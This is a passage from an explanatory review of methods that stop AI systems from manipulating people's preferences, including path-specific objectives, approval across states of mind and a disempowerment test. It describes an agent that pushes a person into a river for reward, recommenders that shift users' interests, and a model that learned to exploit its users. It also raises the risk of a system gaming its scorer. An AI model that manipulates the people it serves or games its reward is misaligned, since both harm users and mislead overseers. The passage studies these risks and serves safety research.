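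Let $Z_a$ be the course the delicate state takes if the agent chooses action $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ its course under some default action $\bar a$. An ordinary agent maximises its expected return, $\mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_a)]$. Farquhar and colleagues' agent instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\bigr]$$

The agent calculates its return as if the delicate state had followed the default course, but still counts the effects of its action on everything else. The objective therefore excludes the causal path from the action through the delicate state to the reward.

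In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the person's position is treated as delicate, with the default that they stay where they are, the agent plans as if the short way will stay blocked whatever it does, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it plans from the person's actual position. A penalty on any change in the person's position might instead have led the agent to hold them in place.

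The path-specific agent is designed to treat a change it causes as if it came from outside. The same assumption, made by mistake, ruined the motors in RoboToy. The method therefore suits only parts of the environment that the designer doesn't want the agent to manage.

It also requires an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't provide this estimate beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. A rough estimate still removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent does.

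A recommender can still change its users' interests when it has no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' news recommender with users' interests marked as delicate, which removed that incentive. Interests still drifted, but more slowly, and with little loss of accuracy. In this simulation people come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests, and accurate ones change them faster because they repeat the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Their method is safe only for stable states, and they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. But if the content a person finds most interesting also radicalises them,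 a recommender could do great harm without any incentive to change their views.

### Influence that people want

All three proposals can also prevent influence that people want. A tutor with a one-step horizon can't learn to teach an idea that takes ten lessons. A penalty for making pupils differ from how they would have turned out without the tutor discourages all teaching. If the pupils' understanding is classed as delicate, the tutor isn't rewarded for improving it. The same problem arises in therapy and in systems that warn drivers of collisions. Krueger and colleagues use the warning system as an example of a desirable shift, because it is useful only if drivers respond and avoid the predicted crash.

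Farquhar and colleagues can answer part of this objection by marking less of the state as delicate. Their recommender gets no credit for changing users' interests, but it is allowed to earn users' loyalty by giving good recommendations. A mathematics tutor could similarly get credit for improving a pupil's algebra but not for changing the pupil's political views. This line is harder to draw for a therapist, whose purpose may be to change the same beliefs and feelings that a designer would want to protect.

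Carroll and colleagues' answer is to allow influence that the person would approve of in every state of mind they could reach. If $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ judged by state of mind $\theta$, they call $\pi$ unambiguously desirable when

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

The rule allows a tutor to teach a pupil who values a course of lessons at 1 beforehand and 5 afterwards, compared with 0 for no lessons, because the pupil prefers the lessons both before and after taking them. It blocks the conspiracy theories because Bob objects to them in his original state of mind, but it blocks the personal trainer for the same reason. It also forbids actions that a person would object to only in a state of mind that few people would trust. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist who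 hates being corrected, the system cannot correct him under the rule even now. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the rule allows only inaction, and suggest that designers then ask whether they should build the system at all.

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment provides a different test, based on the kind of change rather than its size or popularity. By this test, an interaction is harmful to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Good teaching passes easily, while flattery that confirms a delusion fails even if the user is delighted. However, someone must still decide which beliefs are accurate and which values are the person's own. Sharma and colleagues used the definition to examine conversations. But a system that maximised a score based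 on it could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit its users.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective can resolve these conflicts, but they point out that people help one another through changes of mind without a theory of whose preferences count. Teachers and therapists do this within limits, such as the subject being taught or a goal the client has agreed to. A designer can set similar limits by rewarding an AI tutor only for improving a student's algebra, and an AI therapist only for progress towards the client's stated goal. A general-purpose assistant is harder to limit in this way because people use it for many purposes, from homework to marriage problems.
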